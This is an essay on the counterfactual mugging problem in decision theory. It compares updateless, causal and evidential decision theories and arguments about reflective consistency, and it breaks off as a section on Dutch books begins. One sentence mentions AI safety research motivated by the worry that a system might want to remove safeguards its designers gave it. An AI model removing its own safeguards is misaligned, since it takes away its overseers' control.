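# Counterfactual mugging: whether a consistent agent should pay, and whether refusing is irrational

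## The bet and the two ways of valuing it

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Vladimir Nesov gave the problem its name and usual form in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. A powerful being ("Omega" in Nesov's post, "the predictor" here) tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails.

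After the coin lands tails, the predictor explains the arrangement and asks the agent for $100. The agent would get nothing back for paying, but before the toss, an agent that would pay on tails had an even chance of getting $10,000. The dispute is over whether that lost chance gives the agent any reason to pay now.

### The terms of the offer

Nesov's stipulations rule out the ordinary reasons for paying and some easy excuses for refusing. The predictor is honest and the agent knows it, so the agent can't refuse by claiming the offer is a swindle. (When commenters under the post changed the demand from $100 to fifteen murders, one objected that anybody facing it should sooner conclude that he had gone insane. Another called this a dodge and asked what he would do if he were sane.) The predictor can also work out what the agent would do on tails, even when the coin lands heads and the agent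 is never asked to pay.

Nothing else depends on the agent's answer, which rules out reputation and gratitude as reasons to pay. The agent will never meet the predictor again, so paying can't lead to better treatment next time. The agent also learned of the game and the result together, after the toss, so it had no chance to commit itself beforehand.

Nesov also specifies that the coin is deterministic. It lands tails in practically all worlds, and the agent doesn't care about the tiny fraction where it doesn't, so nobody the agent cares about ever receives the $10,000. This rules out a reason to pay that would apply to a quantum coin. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some world, so an agent that cared about its counterparts in other worlds might pay $100 here so that they could collect $10,000 there, which would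 be an ordinary purchase. The deterministic coin is "fair" in the sense that one half is the right probability for somebody who can't tell before the toss how it will land, even if the outcome is already physically determined.

A commenter offered a more everyday case, which is useful mainly for how it differs from the mugging. Two tickets remain in a $10,000 draw, at $100 each. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you when it is worth $5,000 on average. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Several people agreed that you owe it to him. But another commenter pointed out that you will go on living next door to Bob, so the $100 is partly an investment in that friendship. Also, nothing in the story makes Bob's honesty about a winning ticket depend on your willingness to pay for a losing one. In the mugging there is no friendship, and the reward depends only on your willingness to pay.

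### By the prior, and after the toss

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it learns how the coin landed, one half each for heads and tails. A branch is one way the coin can land, with everything that follows from it.

It also matters what exactly the agent is evaluating. An act is what the agent does in the situation it is in, such as keeping the money. A policy says what the agent would do in each situation it might be in. Here only the tails branch contains a choice, so there are just two policies, "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked", and each corresponds to exactly one act. That makes it easy to slide from one to the other without noticing. Their values are very different:

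| | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads | Average by the prior | Value once tails is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Using the prior probabilities, Nesov calculates that a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, while refusing is worth $0. Once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, the probability of heads falls to zero, so paying is worth 1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100.

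The step from one column to the next is updating on evidence. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the standard Bayesian picture, in which the reasoner starts with a large collection of possible environments and rules out those that conflict with what it observes. An updateful agent updates and then chooses the best act given everything it now knows, so it refuses to pay. An updateless agent pays because it chooses the policy that is best by the prior and then follows it.

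"Updateless" is slightly misleading, because an updateless agent still knows that the coin landed tails and can behave differently in different circumstances. As a commenter on Nesov's post put it, the agent should act as its past self would have committed to acting in that situation. The agent uses the observation to determine which line of the policy to carry out, but not to change the weights by which it picked the policy. Updateless decision theory (UDT) turns this into a general rule. Functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative, picks the output that is best for the agent's decision procedure to give wherever that procedure is run or modeled.

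Paying does $10,000 better on heads and refusing does $100 better on tails, so an argument for either policy has to weigh the branches, and the prior supplies the weights. The payer loses money only on tails, so this isn't a Dutch book (a set of individually acceptable bets that together lose money however things turn out). An agent that refuses doesn't lose money in either branch, but forgoes $10,000 on heads.

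Judged by the prior, paying remains the better policy even if tails is much more likely than heads or the predictor is often wrong. If the agent chooses its policy when the probability of tails is q, paying is better as long as 10,000(1 − q) exceeds 100q, which holds until q reaches 100/101, or about 99%. The two valuations therefore differ only because the agent goes from thinking tails probable to being certain of it. With a fair coin and a predictor that is right with the same probability r about payers and refusers, paying is the better policy by the prior whenever r is above 50.5%.

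The $4,950 figure depends on taking the predictor's offer as given. One early critic imagined a rival being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents that would have refused to pay the predictor. Another commenter imagined a box that releases No-mega with probability p and the predictor otherwise, and asked which policy the agent should commit to before opening it. A policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing $10,000p, so refusing is better when p is above about 33%. (The commenter who worked this out got 9/29, about 31%, apparently by entering the $100 as $1,000.) Defenders of paying answered that in Nesov's problem the predictor has already appeared, and that No-mega is no more likely than any other being one could invent. That seems right as a reading of the problem, but it means that the usual case for paying treats the predictor's appearance as known and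 the result of the coin flip as unknown.

### Why causal and evidential decision theory both refuse

The two best-known theories of rational choice disagree about an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which Nesov lists as background to his own, also uses Omega as the predictor. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Omega has already made its prediction and left, and it has been right in all 100 cases observed so far. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

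Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news. Isaacs and Levinstein explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that taking one box is strong evidence that the agent will get the million, while taking both is strong evidence that it will get only $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then under EDT one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box.

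Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act whose effects are best in expectation. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an act A as

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K), summed over K,

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The probabilities P(K) don't shift with the act. In Newcomb's problem the million is either in the box or not, and the agent can't now change that. If the box is full with probability p, one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth the same plus $1,000. CDT takes both. The split persists in recent work: *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) adds a side bet on whether the predictor was right, and there too an agent that has settled on two boxes under CDT would, under EDT, have taken one.

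EDT refuses to pay in the mugging, even though it gives weight to the correlation between choice and prediction. In Newcomb's problem the agent can't see into the opaque box, so its choice is evidence about what the box contains. In the mugging the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying is not evidence about any money still in question. Given tails, the probability of heads is zero even if the agent pays. EDT therefore values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0. CDT assigns the same values, because in every hypothesis K consistent with the observation, the coin landed tails and the only effect of paying is to lose $100.

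Letting the agent see into the box has the same effect in Newcomb's problem. In *coherent care*, an essay on how to compare decision theories, Demski describes a version where the agent can see that the large box is empty, and the predictor would have filled it for an agent willing to leave the small one. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, because the only remaining choice is whether to take the small sum. UDT leaves the small box, because agents with that policy find the large one full. Demski explains that UDT applies EDT's standard to whole policies, while EDT applies it to a single act after the observation. So payers and refusers in the mugging differ mostly in the stage at which they evaluate their options, and the older dispute over causation and evidence has little to do with it.

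A follower of CDT might pay if it thought it could be a simulation, but Nesov's terms exclude this. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, and the simulated agent also hears that the coin landed tails. An agent facing the request might then wonder whether it is the original or the simulation. *When to take one box, when to take two* analyzes Newcomb's problem in this way, with separate cases for a real participant and a simulated one. In the mugging, an agent that thought it might be the simulation and cared about its original would have a causal reason to pay, because its answer might bring about the $10,000. But the agent in Nesov's problem knows that the coin really landed tails, and the predictor needn't run a simulation if it can get the answer another way.

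### Where the bet came from

Nesov posted the problem in March 2009, but a similar one seems to be older. A comment beneath his post quotes the philosopher Kenny Easwaran describing a puzzle by Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. The commenter dates the quoted passage to 2007. In the puzzle, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller may give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny to a beggar that day. Korff's rule was to plan all future decisions to maximize expected utility as it stands now, then stick to the plan, which means giving the penny. The commenter says that Korff "reinvents" counterfactual mugging, but the 2007 date would put Korff's puzzle before Nesov's.

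The beggar corresponds to tails and the god to heads, so the payoffs have the same structure. The setting is more favourable to paying, though, because meetings happen every day. Korff remarked that if people could get food in no other way, they would see the generous doing well and generosity would spread. In Nesov's case, the agent faces the choice only once, and nobody is watching.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009), published on 20 July 2009, gives a version with larger sums. The predictor asks for $1,000 if the coin lands tails, and pays $1,000,000 if it lands heads and the agent would have paid on tails. (Heads and tails are swapped here to match Nesov's version.) Under the prior probabilities, a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,500. Yudkowsky at first credited the problem to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, then corrected himself. Nesov had invented it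 independently, and Drescher's dilemma was a Newcomb problem with a transparent box, which the predictor fills only if it expects the agent to take just that box whether it looks full or empty.

Yudkowsky thought "yes" was obviously the only reflectively consistent answer, meaning the only one an agent could give if it wouldn't want to replace its own way of deciding after examining it. But he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted to decide "as if" he didn't know how the coin had landed, and he couldn't formally explain how a decision made with one state of knowledge could depend on what he would have decided with another.

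*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, August 2009) proposed the theory from which UDT descends. Dai treats possible universes as programs P1, P2, P3 and so on. An agent that doesn't know which program is its own has preferences over whole lists ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is the complete history of what happens in P1, E2 is the history of P2, and so on. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, a probability for each program and a utility for each history are enough to represent those preferences. In the mugging, the coin lands tails in one program and heads in another. The agent looks for the output that gives the best list overall, and it still considers what happens in the heads program after seeing tails.

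### Committing, building and answering

People who discuss counterfactual mugging often conflate three questions that can have different answers: what the agent should commit to before the coin toss, what kind of agent someone should build, and what the agent should do when the predictor asks for payment.

The case for committing in advance to pay is the least contested. An agent that heard of the game early enough could, as Nesov suggests, sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it ever refused the predictor. On tails it would then lose either $100 or $1,000, so it should pay according to both CDT and EDT. Even a follower of CDT has reason to sign, because the signature comes before the prediction and helps to cause it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly says of Newcomb's problem that an agent uncontroversially should bind itself to taking one box if it can do so before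 the predictor makes its prediction. He adds that binding turns the agent's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer decides anything. Agreeing that an agent should bind itself therefore doesn't settle what an unbound agent should choose, and the agent in Nesov's problem is unbound.

A builder who doesn't know how the coin will land, and whose design the predictor will inspect, does $4,950 better on average by building an agent that pays. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) separates this kind of question from the question of what a theory prescribes. It first works out which boxes each theory tells an agent to take in Newcomb's problem, then how an agent would fare if its theory were set to one or another. The second result depends on how the prediction comes about. At one extreme, the agent's theory fully determines the prediction, and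 an agent that follows EDT gets the million. At the other, the theory has no effect on the prediction, so an agent that follows CDT faces the same opaque box as one that follows EDT and leaves with $1,000 more.

A design may clearly make money without choosing rationally. The essay *Can you control the past?* gives the two-boxer's argument for this using a deliberately silly case. If the predictor gives millions to people who believe that Paris is in Ohio, it might be worth altering yourself to believe it, but the belief would still be false. Demski accepts that advising an agent is different from designing one, but he rejects the conclusion that UDT and its rivals merely answer different questions. He sees an agent as centrally a collection of related decisions with a shared purpose, and he thinks good advice to one part shouldn't set it against the rest.

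The commenters under Nesov's post had reached the same disagreement within a few exchanges. One argued that a person who wants to be the sort who does X in situation Y had better do X when Y happens. Someone replied that this situation is different, because the coin has already landed and the even chance of $10,000 that made it worth being that sort of person is gone.

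## What reflective consistency requires

Commenters on Nesov's post disagreed about whether someone who wanted to be a payer before the toss has to pay after it. The dispute involves two kinds of consistency that are easy to confuse. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, it still wants to do what it earlier planned to do in that case. Yudkowsky had in mind reflective consistency, which requires that an agent not want to replace its way of deciding with another.

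In counterfactual mugging, an updateful agent seems both to depart from its best plan and to have a reason to change its decision method. If it thinks about the bet beforehand, it wants its later self to pay but expects it to refuse, so it would prefer a different method. But either problem can occur without the other. One commenter in the thread under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a being that kills the family of anyone who isn't an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist", presumably someone who takes whichever option comes first in the alphabet. An agent that met this being might have carried out every plan it ever made and still have an excellent reason to change how it decides. An agent's acts can also depart from its best plan without giving it any reason to bind its later choices.

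### Plans, acts and news

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz distinguishes four principles that might be called dynamic consistency. A plan specifies an act for each point where the agent has a choice. It is choosable if an agent that could decide the whole sequence at once could rationally choose it. It is implementable if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at each point. Schwarz tests the principles against two versions of CDT. Both allow only options that still look best assuming the agent takes them. The permissive version allows all of these, and the version Schwarz prefers allows only the best of them.

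| Principle | What it requires | Does CDT satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| DC1 | A choosable plan is implementable | Permissive version: yes, outside some bizarre cases. Schwarz's version: no |
| DC2 | If a plan has the highest expected utility, so does each of its acts once the agent has done the earlier ones | No |
| DC3 | If a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it is still choosable partway through | Permissive version: yes. Schwarz's version: no |
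| DC4 | If a plan has the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent follows it, so does each of its acts on that supposition | Yes, given two assumptions about how the agent foresees its later choices |

His counterexample to DC1 adapts a case from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. The agent can take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor foresees the agent's choice among these options but can't foresee how the coin will land. Before the opaque box is opened, the agent must also bet on whether the predictor correctly predicted how many boxes the agent took. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

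| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet "right" | $75 on average | −$25 on average |
| Toss the coin, bet "wrong" | $125 on average | $25 on average |

Suppose the agent must choose its boxes and its bet together, as one plan. If it plans to take one box, it should think the predictor foresaw that, so taking both boxes and betting "wrong" looks better. If it plans to take both, taking one box and betting "wrong" looks better. The only plan it has no reason to abandon is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 if the two predictions are equally likely. But an agent that makes its choices one at a time can take one box, expect to bet "right" afterwards, and collect $125. If it had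 taken both boxes, it would still have bet "right" and ended up with $25.

So the agent doesn't carry out the only plan it could have chosen, and it ends up richer. Schwarz concludes that an agent able to bind its later choice in this case should not do so. A mismatch between plan and act therefore shows that an agent would want to rewrite itself only if the mismatch leaves the agent worse off by its own estimate, as it does in the mugging.

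The mugging also falls outside all four principles as Schwarz states them, because he assumes that no relevant news about the world arrives between the choices, and the result of the coin toss is relevant news. Showing that the refuser is dynamically inconsistent would require a principle that covers conditional plans, and Schwarz suspects that CDT may have trouble with such plans.

The suspicion comes from a case that a commenter put to Schwarz. An agent picks box A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next box in the cycle. The predictor puts nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a $100 debt in the one after. Planning to swap is silly, because the agent could pick the next box at the start and save $60. Yet once the agent has a box, CDT values swapping $40 above keeping, however likely the agent thinks it is to swap. Schwarz replied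 that the case breaks his condition about news if the agent picks its first box at random and then learns which it got, but he still found the case worrying.

In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz proposes that an agent that prefers A to B on every possible answer to some question should also prefer A to B before it knows the answer. An agent that violates this principle can plan to choose one option and stick to it, then switch no matter what it learns. In the mugging, the question would be how the coin landed. Refusing does better on tails and a policy of paying does better on heads, so the principle rules out neither paying nor refusing.

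### The argument from self-modification

The best-known argument for paying starts from reflective consistency. It has four steps:

1. An updateful agent that considers such bets in advance can see that it would refuse on tails, and that an agent that paid would do $4,950 better by its present estimate.
2. If it could rewrite itself for free, it would turn itself into an agent that pays.
3. A way of deciding that its owner would rewrite on examining it is defective.
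4. So an agent that has just heard "tails" should decide as the rewritten agent would, and pay.

Yudkowsky gave a short version of this argument in the 2009 thread. He wrote that he worked on AI, particularly on decision systems that are stable under self-modification. He argued that any agent that doesn't pay in situations like this will modify itself so that it does, and said he didn't spend much time on theories that are unstable under reflection. When somebody complained that special cases for such bets would add clutter, he answered that a theory that needs special cases isn't reflectively consistent anyway. In a good theory, "What would you precommit to?" and "What will you do?" are the same question.

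Yudkowsky's short version leaves open which state of knowledge the precommitting agent is in. One commenter proposed that an agent should do whatever its past self would have precommitted to, given perfect knowledge and the agent's current preferences. He then noticed that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin would land tails and committed to nothing. Another commenter pointed out that, given what the agent knows before the toss, it would like to have committed itself to paying, but given what it knows when the predictor asks for the money, it would like to have avoided any such commitment. The short version doesn't explain why the agent should use the older information.

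In his fuller version, from December 2019, Abram Demski does try to answer it. Chris Leong had asked on LessWrong why anybody should pay once the coin has landed. Demski replied that thinking about decisions in the abstract is largely a way to work out how one would like to decide in future. Somebody doing that should count it against a decision method if a person using it would want to commit to one choice in advance but would then make a different one in the moment.

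Demski compares the mugging to a trip to the grocery store. There is nothing odd about going home when you learn that the store is closed, unless you had already thought you should go *even if the store is closed*. He thinks an updateful agent makes this odd kind of reversal in the mugging. It had already considered the possibility of tails and wanted to pay in that case, so when the coin lands tails, it learns nothing it hadn't allowed for.

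Demski also answers the objection that each method can approve of itself. An evidential decision theorist might ask which acts will have the highest expected value in each future situation, as judged in that situation. EDT passes, because those are the acts it recommends. But Demski doesn't consider this a real test, because any method would pass if judged by its own later verdicts. He thinks the agent should evaluate its future acts by its present estimate of their value, which leads it to something like UDT. It will still think paying is right after hearing "tails", because by then it is updateless.

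An agent could object that its preferences before the toss differ from its preferences after it. Demski answers that the agent would then have to regret being unable to change its later self, and that in a theory of rational agency, preferences should mostly stay the same over time. That seems fair here, because the agent wants money just as much after the toss as before it.

Demski hedges this argument more than Yudkowsky did. He says much of it fails for agents that can't think everything through in advance, and he had become pessimistic about UDT-like theories while still believing it right to pay. His paper *Understanding Trust* treats the general problem formally and sketches results for several versions of UDT about which properties of an agent persist over time (he calls this "tiling"). The motive is AI safety, since a designer who gives a system safeguards also needs the system not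 to want to remove them.

### The updateless rule, and when it makes a difference

UDT turns the idea of deciding as one would have committed to decide into a formula. Write π for a policy, which assigns an act π(x) to each observation x the agent might make. Write P(b) for the prior probability of branch b, and U(b, π) for the payoff in that branch to an agent with policy π. The updateless agent finds the policy π* that maximizes

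Σ P(b) · U(b, π), summed over all branches b,

and when it observes x, it does π*(x). The updateful agent waits until it has observed x and then looks for the act a that maximizes

Σ P(b | x) · u(b, a), summed over all branches b,

where P(b | x) is the probability of the branch given the observation and u(b, a) is the payoff for doing a in it.

In most problems the two rules give the same answer, and a short derivation shows why. Suppose that the payoff in each branch depends only on what the agent does in that branch. If the agent observes x in branch b, then U(b, π) is just u(b, π(x)). Now sort the branches into groups, one for each observation. The total to be maximized is the sum, over all the groups, of

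Σ P(b) · u(b, π(x)), summed over the branches where the agent observes x.

Each group contains only one act, the one that the policy assigns to x, so the agent can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each group separately. Within a group, P(b) equals P(x) · P(b | x), and P(x) is a positive number that doesn't depend on what the agent does. Dropping P(x) doesn't change which act is best, and it leaves the updateful formula. The best policy therefore assigns to each observation the act that an updateful agent would choose after making it.

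In a version of the mugging without a prediction, a stranger asks for $100 on tails and offers nothing back, and on heads he gives the agent $10,000 whether or not the agent would pay on tails. By the prior probabilities, paying is still worth $4,950, but refusing is now worth ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,000 = $5,000, so the updateless agent refuses. It still counts the heads branch, but the $10,000 is the same under both policies and doesn't affect the choice.

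Once the predictor is restored, the payoff on heads is $10,000 if π(tails) is "pay" and nothing if π(tails) is "refuse", so the heads and tails groups no longer separate. A policy of paying on tails has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. The updateful rule leaves out the ½ × $10,000 term.

Dai explained the same thing in terms of programs in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An agent that receives an input can safely ignore any program that never calls it with that input, as long as what happens in the program is logically independent of the agent's output. It doesn't need to set the program's probability to zero and rescale the rest. In the mugging, the program for heads never calls the agent with a request for money, but it does contain a prediction of what the agent would do on tails. What happens in that program therefore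 depends logically on the agent's output, so the agent can't ignore it.

The agent chooses a whole policy in this formula because an agent that chooses one output at a time can fail to coordinate its choices. For example, suppose an agent sees a coin land and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that evaluates only its output for heads might take $10 because it expects to take $10 on tails. Dai's first formulation of UDT had this problem, and he fixed it by having the agent compare complete policies, of which "always take $20" is the best. In the mugging, the agent has a choice only on tails, so the fix makes no difference.

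The dispute over updateless choice is limited to cases where a prediction or similar link connects the branches. Without such a link, an updateful agent carries out the policy it would have chosen by the prior. In the mugging, updating on the coin result leads the agent to depart from that policy only because the heads payoff depends on what it would do on tails.

### Predictions already made

The second step of the argument, that a refuser would rewrite itself, depends on when the agent gets the chance. Suppose the predictor models the agent some time before the agent learns how the coin landed. The agent might then consider rewriting itself at any of three moments.

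| When the agent considers it | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor models it | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After that, but before it learns the result | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After it learns that the coin landed tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

CDT favours becoming a payer only while that can still influence the prediction. After that, the change would gain the agent nothing and cost it $50 on average, because it would have a 50% chance of paying $100. An agent that follows EDT still favours becoming a payer after the prediction, provided that it treats its decision as strong evidence of what the predictor expects, but no longer does once it knows the coin landed tails.

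A follower of CDT that rewrote itself today would therefore pay in bets whose predictions are made after the rewrite and refuse in bets whose predictions were made before it. Yudkowsky's phrase "situations like this" covers both kinds of bet. In Nesov's problem, the agent hears about the game after the toss, when the predictor may have finished modeling it long ago. The agent could then accept the argument for every future bet, rewrite itself accordingly and still keep the $100. After that, it wouldn't want to change its way of deciding, so it would meet the requirement of reflective consistency if this only means being content with one's current method. The argument supports paying only under the stronger requirement that the agent act on the method it would have endorsed at some earlier time, before it knew the result.

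Leong did not object to commitments about the future, but he was asking about a mugging the agent already faces. To extend the argument, he suggested that an agent might resolve to pay in all such cases before it hears of any particular one, even if a predictor set up the bet before the agent existed. According to the table, this helps EDT but not CDT, because a resolution made now cannot influence a prediction already made.

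Demski responded that agents don't appear from nowhere. Something evolved or built them, and he saw no difference in principle between that earlier work and thinking ahead. But he granted that a builder who already knew the coin had landed tails would have no motive to build an agent that pays in that case. How far an agent should act as if it doesn't know the result is a separate problem. Demski also thought an agent could refuse a finite number of muggings while it was still learning, and would be clearly wrong only if it refused forever. Leong replied that, for an agent that faces just one mugging, this sounds a lot like permission to refuse. Demski partly agreed. He said that in a pure one-shot case the agent has had no chance to learn, so refusing is reasonable, but so is any other behavior.

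That is a large concession, because Nesov's problem is a one-shot case. The argument from self-modification keeps some force, since an agent can learn how to handle a bet by thinking about similar ones or watching other agents face them. But it applies more clearly to an agent that has had time to consider such bets than to the surprised agent of the original story.

### Whether a method its owner would rewrite is defective

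Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines something close to the third step, the claim that a method is defective if its owner would rewrite it. Following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, he calls a decision rule self-recommending if, when used to choose among strategies, it ranks the behavior of its own followers among the best. He points out that we shouldn't expect a rule to recommend itself from every point of view. An agent that knows a coin landed heads, and knows it will forget this before it can bet, might prefer a strategy of always betting on heads to its own rule. It would prefer this because its later credences will be faulty, and there may be nothing wrong with the rule. The same goes for an agent that expects its desires to change or expects to give in to temptation.

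Meacham considers only agents that expect to update correctly, keep the same desires and stick to their rule. Even then, EDT and CDT both fail. EDT fails in the Newcomb problem with transparent boxes, where its followers can expect to find $1,000, while followers of a rule that always leaves the smaller sum can expect to find $1 million.

CDT fails in a case called Satan's Apple, which involves no predictor. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, making infinitely many offers in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many she loses 10 units. Taking each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so if she follows CDT, she takes them all and ends up at −9. She can see at the start that she would do better to take the first hundred pieces and stop.

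Defenders of standard decision theory usually blame the agent's circumstances. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the apple case, held that Eve's trouble is that she can't bind herself. If she could, she would commit to some finite number of pieces and do very well. Meacham generalizes this into what he calls the Binding Principle, which says that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. An agent that refuses to pay in the mugging could use the same defence, because it would have committed itself to paying if it had been given the chance.

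Meacham rejects the principle. A case in which the agent can bind itself has extra options and is therefore a different case, and doing well there is no excuse for doing badly here. He accepts a weaker claim, that a theory isn't at fault for a result that *no* theory could avoid without binding. But some theories do avoid these results. His own example, cohesive decision theory, picks the strategy CS that maximizes

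CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w), summed over possible worlds w,

where ic stands for the agent's initial credences and iu for its initial utilities. The agent then does whatever that strategy prescribes for its present situation. In effect, it does what it would have bound itself to do, without needing willpower or an earlier commitment.

Meacham's theory is very close to the updateless rule, which also evaluates complete strategies by credences from before the evidence came in. His strategies assign acts to decision problems, each made up of the agent's current credences, utilities and options, while updateless policies assign acts to observations. A bigger difference is that the term ic(w : CS) can be read evidentially or causally. With initial credences of one half for heads and tails, the theory recommends paying in the mugging if the term is read evidentially, but might not if it is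 read causally. Meacham notes that if a predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, even a causal decision theorist who could bind itself would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since it can't affect the prediction. By the same reasoning, a causal version of his theory would recommend refusing to pay a predictor that had modeled the agent before its birth. Going back to initial credences brings the heads branch back into the calculation, but the theory recommends paying only if it also counts the link between the strategy and the prediction.

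Several people asked Meacham why an agent should choose what seems reasonable by its initial credences when it has better ones now. He replies that this objection is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means whatever maximizes expected utility by current credences, the objector has assumed standard theory. If it means whatever cohesive theory prescribes, then the agent *is* doing what is reasonable by its current credences. He says the theory is justified because it gives intuitively correct answers. This is a respectable way to support a theory, and it helps with Satan's Apple, where few people would defend taking every piece. It helps much less with the mugging, because people have conflicting intuitions about the answer.

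The refuser can deny that acts must fit together into the best plan, which is a better defence than bad luck. Schwarz's post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* starts from the principle that a plan is choosable if and only if it is implementable. His preferred form of CDT violates both directions of this principle in the betting case above, and he doesn't think this is obviously a flaw. At any moment an agent controls only its present act, so it should treat its future acts like someone else's. Two people who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better by both cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. Evaluating the whole plan likewise assumes control that the agent doesn't have.

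Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, argue that there is no general rational pressure for an agent's credences to cohere over time, though there is in particular cases. Bayesians usually hold that credences should cohere over time because the agent will suffer if they don't. But groups whose members have mismatched credences suffer too, and there is no general rational pressure on one person to agree with another. If Easwaran and Stern are right, an agent isn't irrational merely because its earlier and later selves disagree about the $100. Anyone who says it is irrational has to explain why the mugging is one of the cases where the pressure applies.

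The third step therefore holds only with restrictions. An agent's wish to rewrite itself is evidence against its decision method unless the wish comes from expected forgetting, changed desires, weakness or a being that simply rewards some other method. The first three are absent from the mugging, and the last doesn't quite apply, since the predictor responds to what the agent would do, not to how it decides. So the wish counts against refusing. Leong agreed but thought this inconclusive, because it might persuade someone to give up $100 but not to be tortured.

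### Is the appeal to the average circular?

Leong's main objection was that the case for paying assumes what it sets out to prove. Payers want to show that an agent should take account of a branch it knows to be unreal. They point out that agents that do so get more on average. But the average includes the payoff in that branch. Anyone who thinks the heads branch is irrelevant once the coin has landed tails will think the same of an average that has $10,000 from heads in it. (Leong wasn't arguing that agents should refuse. He favoured updateless reasoning himself and wanted a better argument for it.)

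Demski replied that the people discussing the problem are thinking ahead, even if the agent in the story is not. They haven't seen a coin land, so heads and tails are both possible for them, and the description of the bet includes both. Without heads, it would be a different problem, in which a powerful being asks for $100 for no reason. If decision theory is meant to guide future acts, the relevant average is the one available while doing the theory, which covers both outcomes. An updateful agent can accept this and reason its way to an updateless policy, so the argument doesn't presuppose its conclusion. Demski thought the objection was the circular one, because saying "but we know we aren't in that branch" already evaluates the choice updatefully.

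Leong called this something close to proof by definition. We can equally imagine a mugging that is happening now, to someone who had no time to prepare. The scenario does require that the coin could have landed heads, but that possibility is only counterfactual, and the original question was whether counterfactual possibilities matter. Whether an agent might simply care about them is a separate question.

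Demski seems right that people choosing a method in advance can use the average without circularity, because both branches are still open to them. But Leong had already conceded that point. Demski himself said that if the point of decision theory were to help with the current decision, his argument would make no sense and Leong's would. The agent in Nesov's story is deliberating about the current decision, so the circularity objection still applies to anyone who tells that agent to pay because paying does better on average. It doesn't follow that the agent should refuse. The refuser's figure of −$100 depends on the updated probabilities, and whether to use those is equally in dispute. Leong admitted that he had no argument from first principles for starting with them, but thought an ordinary person would start there.

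The grocery store example is meant to break this tie because it doesn't rely on the average. Demski's complaint was that the updateful agent first thinks it should pay if the coin lands tails, then thinks it shouldn't once it learns that the coin did. But a careful refuser never thinks it should pay. Before the toss, it thinks that refusing would be the better act if the coin landed tails, and also that it would gain by being bound to pay. After seeing tails, it still thinks refusing is the better act, but it no longer wishes it were bound, because it can't win the $10,000 that made being bound attractive. Only its opinion of the policy has changed, because it learned how the coin landed. Calling that change a failure already assumes that the agent should choose its act according to the policy's value under the prior.

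## What a sure loss can prove

Payers and refusers disagree about how to weigh the two branches, so an argument that doesn't depend on the weights would be useful. A Dutch book seems to provide one, because an agent that accepts all of its bets loses money whatever probabilities we assign to the branches.

### A book made at one time

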